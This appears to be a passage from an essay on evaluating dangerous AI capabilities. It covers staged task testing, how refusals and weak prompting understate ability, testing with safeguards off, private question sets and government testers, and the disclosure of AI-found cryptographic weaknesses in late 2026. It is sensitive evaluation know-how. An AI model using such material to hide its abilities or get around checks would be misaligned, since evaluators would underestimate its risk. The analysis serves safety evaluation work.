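A model that detected only half of its failures would succeed about 75 percent of the time. All three models would have the same five test scores.

The failures may not be independent either. A model that sometimes misunderstands the whole project might fail every stage on one attempt in ten and none on the other nine. It would then complete the project 90 percent of the time without retries. If each stage failed just as often but no attempt contained more than one failure, the model would succeed only 50 percent of the time.

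For now, we have some reason to expect the lower figures when models work alone. The agents in TruthInsightBench rarely tried to disprove their own claims, and an agent that doesn't look for its mistakes won't redo the steps it got wrong. But a person working with the model might notice them. Testing stages separately can also overstate a model's ability, because the evaluator usually supplies correct materials at the start of each stage, while in a real project each stage starts with whatever the previous one produced, including any errors.

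Evaluators could measure some of this with a harmless project that has similar stages. They would test the model on each stage separately and then on the whole project. If the separate scores implied a 59 percent success rate for the whole project and the model completed it 80 percent of the time, the model would evidently be good at recovering from failures, at least in harmless work.

Splitting a dangerous task into stages doesn't completely remove the information hazard. A reader could learn from a carefully chosen set of stages which steps the project requires, and working those out may be a valuable part of the project. A thorough benchmark may therefore have to keep even its list of stages private.

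### Stopping before the hazardous step

The Nth Country Experiment, whose physicists worked in isolation from weapons experts, stopped at a paper design, so historians can still argue about whether it succeeded. Cryptographers have a neater way to test attacks safely. Many modern ciphers scramble data in a series of rounds, and researchers try new attacks on versions with fewer rounds than the real cipher. A successful attack shows skill without exposing anyone's data.

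AI companies now test models this way. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. They also found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. Neither attack affected any system in everyday use.

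Results on a shortened cipher may say little about the full one. Suppose that every extra round makes an attack a million times slower. A method that broke seven rounds in an hour would take

(10^6)^3 = 10^18 hours

to break ten, or about 100 trillion years. The shortened cipher is a safe test only because of this gap, and a model that could close it would have broken the real cipher.

### Refusals, weak prompting and too few attempts

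Some test results make a model look less capable than it is, often because developers have trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about hazardous biology, refuses 40 and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 54 percent, but it answered 90 percent of the questions it attempted correctly. If it had attempted them all, its score could have been anything from 54 to 94 percent, because the questions it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

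*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures hazardous knowledge and the tendency to refuse separately. This makes sense because testing with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get from the model, while testing with them off comes closer to showing what a thief could get from a stolen copy. Hong's trial with beginners and AISI's network tests both used models with safeguards off. Such a model is itself dangerous, so developers have to be careful about which outside testers they give it to.

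A model may also do badly because the evaluator gave it vague instructions, poor tools or too little time. For example, extra computation alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ASI-Bench. An evaluator with a week and a small budget can easily miss an ability that a determined user would find in a year.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, since a model with that rate would fail all ten about one time in 20. After 300 failures in a row, the limit is still about 1 percent. Someone with 300 attempts of their own at that rate would have

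1 − 0.99^300 = 95 percent

as their chance of at least one success. This matters most in fields such as computer security, where attempts are cheap and it is easy to see which one worked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that tests can't prove that a model completely lacks a dangerous ability. They can set an upper limit on the risk, provided that the evaluator reports how hard they tried.

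### Private questions and government testers

Unpublished questions protect against both contamination and the spread of hazardous knowledge. The best-known public alternative is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Researchers also use it to test methods for removing such knowledge from models. Anyone can inspect its questions, but they can also end up in training data.

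A shortage of graders also limits testing. A question that is too dangerous to publish needs a grader who is allowed to see the answer and able to judge it, and there may be only a few dozen such people in a country. Small panels give unreliable results, as when Anthropic's three chemistry experts disagreed about Claude Mythos 5.1. Security clearances make it harder to recruit more graders.

A government can solve part of the problem because it already employs people who know the secrets and can compare a model's answer with classified knowledge, as the Livermore laboratory did with its physicists' design. In the United States, VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The administration has rejected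 or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models by attacking them.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the administration rejected a model because of strong evidence, a faulty test or politics. AISI, by contrast, publishes a good deal about its cybersecurity tests, including the setup error on Zero Energy. If a secret test had the same error, the public would probably never find out.

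### The lattice results of November 2026

That autumn, companies had to decide what to do with dangerous knowledge from their own tests. Anthropic's published results concern post-quantum cryptography, a group of encryption methods that should resist future quantum computers. Many rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. Some lattices have extra structure, which makes the encryption more efficient but gives an attacker more to exploit. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices.

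While testing what its unreleased models could do, Anthropic found a new quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems. Its running time grows roughly as

n^(c · log₂ n),

where n is the size of each structured component and c depends on how many components there are. Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial growth, and it is far slower than exponential growth. The table compares the two, with c set to 1 for simplicity.

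| n | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) | Exponential: 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 512 | 2^81 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |

Increasing n therefore adds much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

The standards are still safe from this attack because the real value of c is so large. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Those versions have n = 256, so c would have to be well above

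1,000 / 64 = 16.

Older attacks need much less computation, but even they are far beyond practical reach. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components while keeping n fixed at 256, so the table doesn't describe how they scale.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. Anthropic sent drafts of its papers to several members and to the US government on November 16, two weeks before publication (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). By the time the panel announced itself, rumors of a break in encryption were spreading online, but no public evidence had confirmed a practical break (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Anthropic published the papers on November 30, and CIRG released its assessment the same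 day, advising everyone to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography and to use the highest security level they could. Three days later, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

Anthropic had handled its summer findings similarly. It asked outside academics to validate them, gave government and industry advance copies, and coordinated the announcement with HAWK's developers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026).

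CIRG also asked AI companies to publish their failures, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into attacking each one. Anthropic reported that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that the lattices are secure. A failed attack is reassuring only if the attacker was capable and tried hard, so readers need to know the effort as well as the result.

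### The discoveries that stayed secret

A separate set of discoveries was more worrying. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed findings that affect some of the cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

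VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it's unclear whether they all did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

The companies had withheld findings that might be usable and published an attack that nobody can carry out. This is a sensible way to reduce the danger, but published results will therefore tend to understate what the models can do. Someone who had read only the lattice papers would have concluded that AI's attacks on encryption were still theoretical.

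### Secrets that people guessed

Publishing a conclusion can reveal more than the publisher intends. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) describes how the lattice paper's title leaked. Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the title, a fingerprint calculated from the text, which would let him prove later that he had known it. A hash can't be reversed to recover the text, but anyone can guess a title, calculate its hash and check whether the two match. Michael DeBono found the title this way with help from two AI models.

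If there were a billion plausible titles, a computer could check them all in minutes. If Hoskinson had attached a secret random 128-bit number to the title before calculating the hash, there would have been 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possibilities to check for each title, making guessing impractical.

Before a secret test, evaluators could publish a hash of the questions, the pass mark and a random number. An auditor who later saw the originals could confirm that nobody had changed them after the results came in. This would answer complaints about changing the standard, but it wouldn't show that the questions were any good.

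Official advice is harder to protect, because people can't act on it unless it tells them what to do. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the NSA's new advice with its older recommendations and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The government had not confirmed this, and Valsorda may be wrong. But an attacker could make the same inference from the advice and start looking for the weakness.

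The results of weapons tests can leak information in a similar way. If a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold, thieves learn which model to steal.

Companies could still publish much more than they do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, finds that many companies report too little about how they ran the tests, what they found and how the results affected their judgment. Much of this information would be harmless to publish. A report can give the number of questions, the experts' scores, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on without printing the questions.

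### Should outsiders be able to check?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about disclosure but not a slowdown in research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that people can trust modern encryption because researchers have spent decades openly attacking it and reviewing each other's work. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser cofounded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers share this view.

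The way the secret discoveries came about gives her some support, since two companies made them independently. Suppose that five other groups could make the same discovery, and that each has a 10 percent chance of doing so in any three months. The chance that at least one of them succeeds within a year is

1 − 0.9^20 = 88 percent.

If these made-up figures are roughly right, secrecy gains months rather than years, but even months can be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

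The security researcher Christopher Soghoian is more critical of the secrecy. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST's statement doesn't name any affected algorithm or seem to address the private disclosures. The public therefore has to rely on hints, and organizations may break important systems by rushing to replace their encryption. He wants cryptographers briefed and allowed to speak. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. An agency that breaks codes may have its own reasons to keep quiet about a flaw, so it is an awkward choice as the only judge of what the public should know.

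The NSA, however, is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and make it harder for commercial users to use AI to find cryptographic weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Such rules would make leaks less likely, but they would also exclude many of the people best able to spot a mistake, since US clearances are generally only for citizens and cryptography is an international field.

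The case for openness about weapons depends largely on how much defenders can do with the information. In cryptography they can do a lot, because organizations can replace weak methods with stronger ones that already exist. If the design of a new biological weapon were published, defenders might need years to develop a vaccine or treatment, while anyone who had read the design could start work on the weapon immediately. In biology it therefore makes sense to publish test methods and scores, but not the answers.

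A possible compromise is for independent reviewers to see everything and publish only their judgment. Outsiders would have to trust the reviewers, who would at least be separate from the company that wants to sell the model and the agency that wants secrecy. The arrangement depends on what the reviewers are free to publish. For example, readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic know about the company's redactions only because METR could disclose them.
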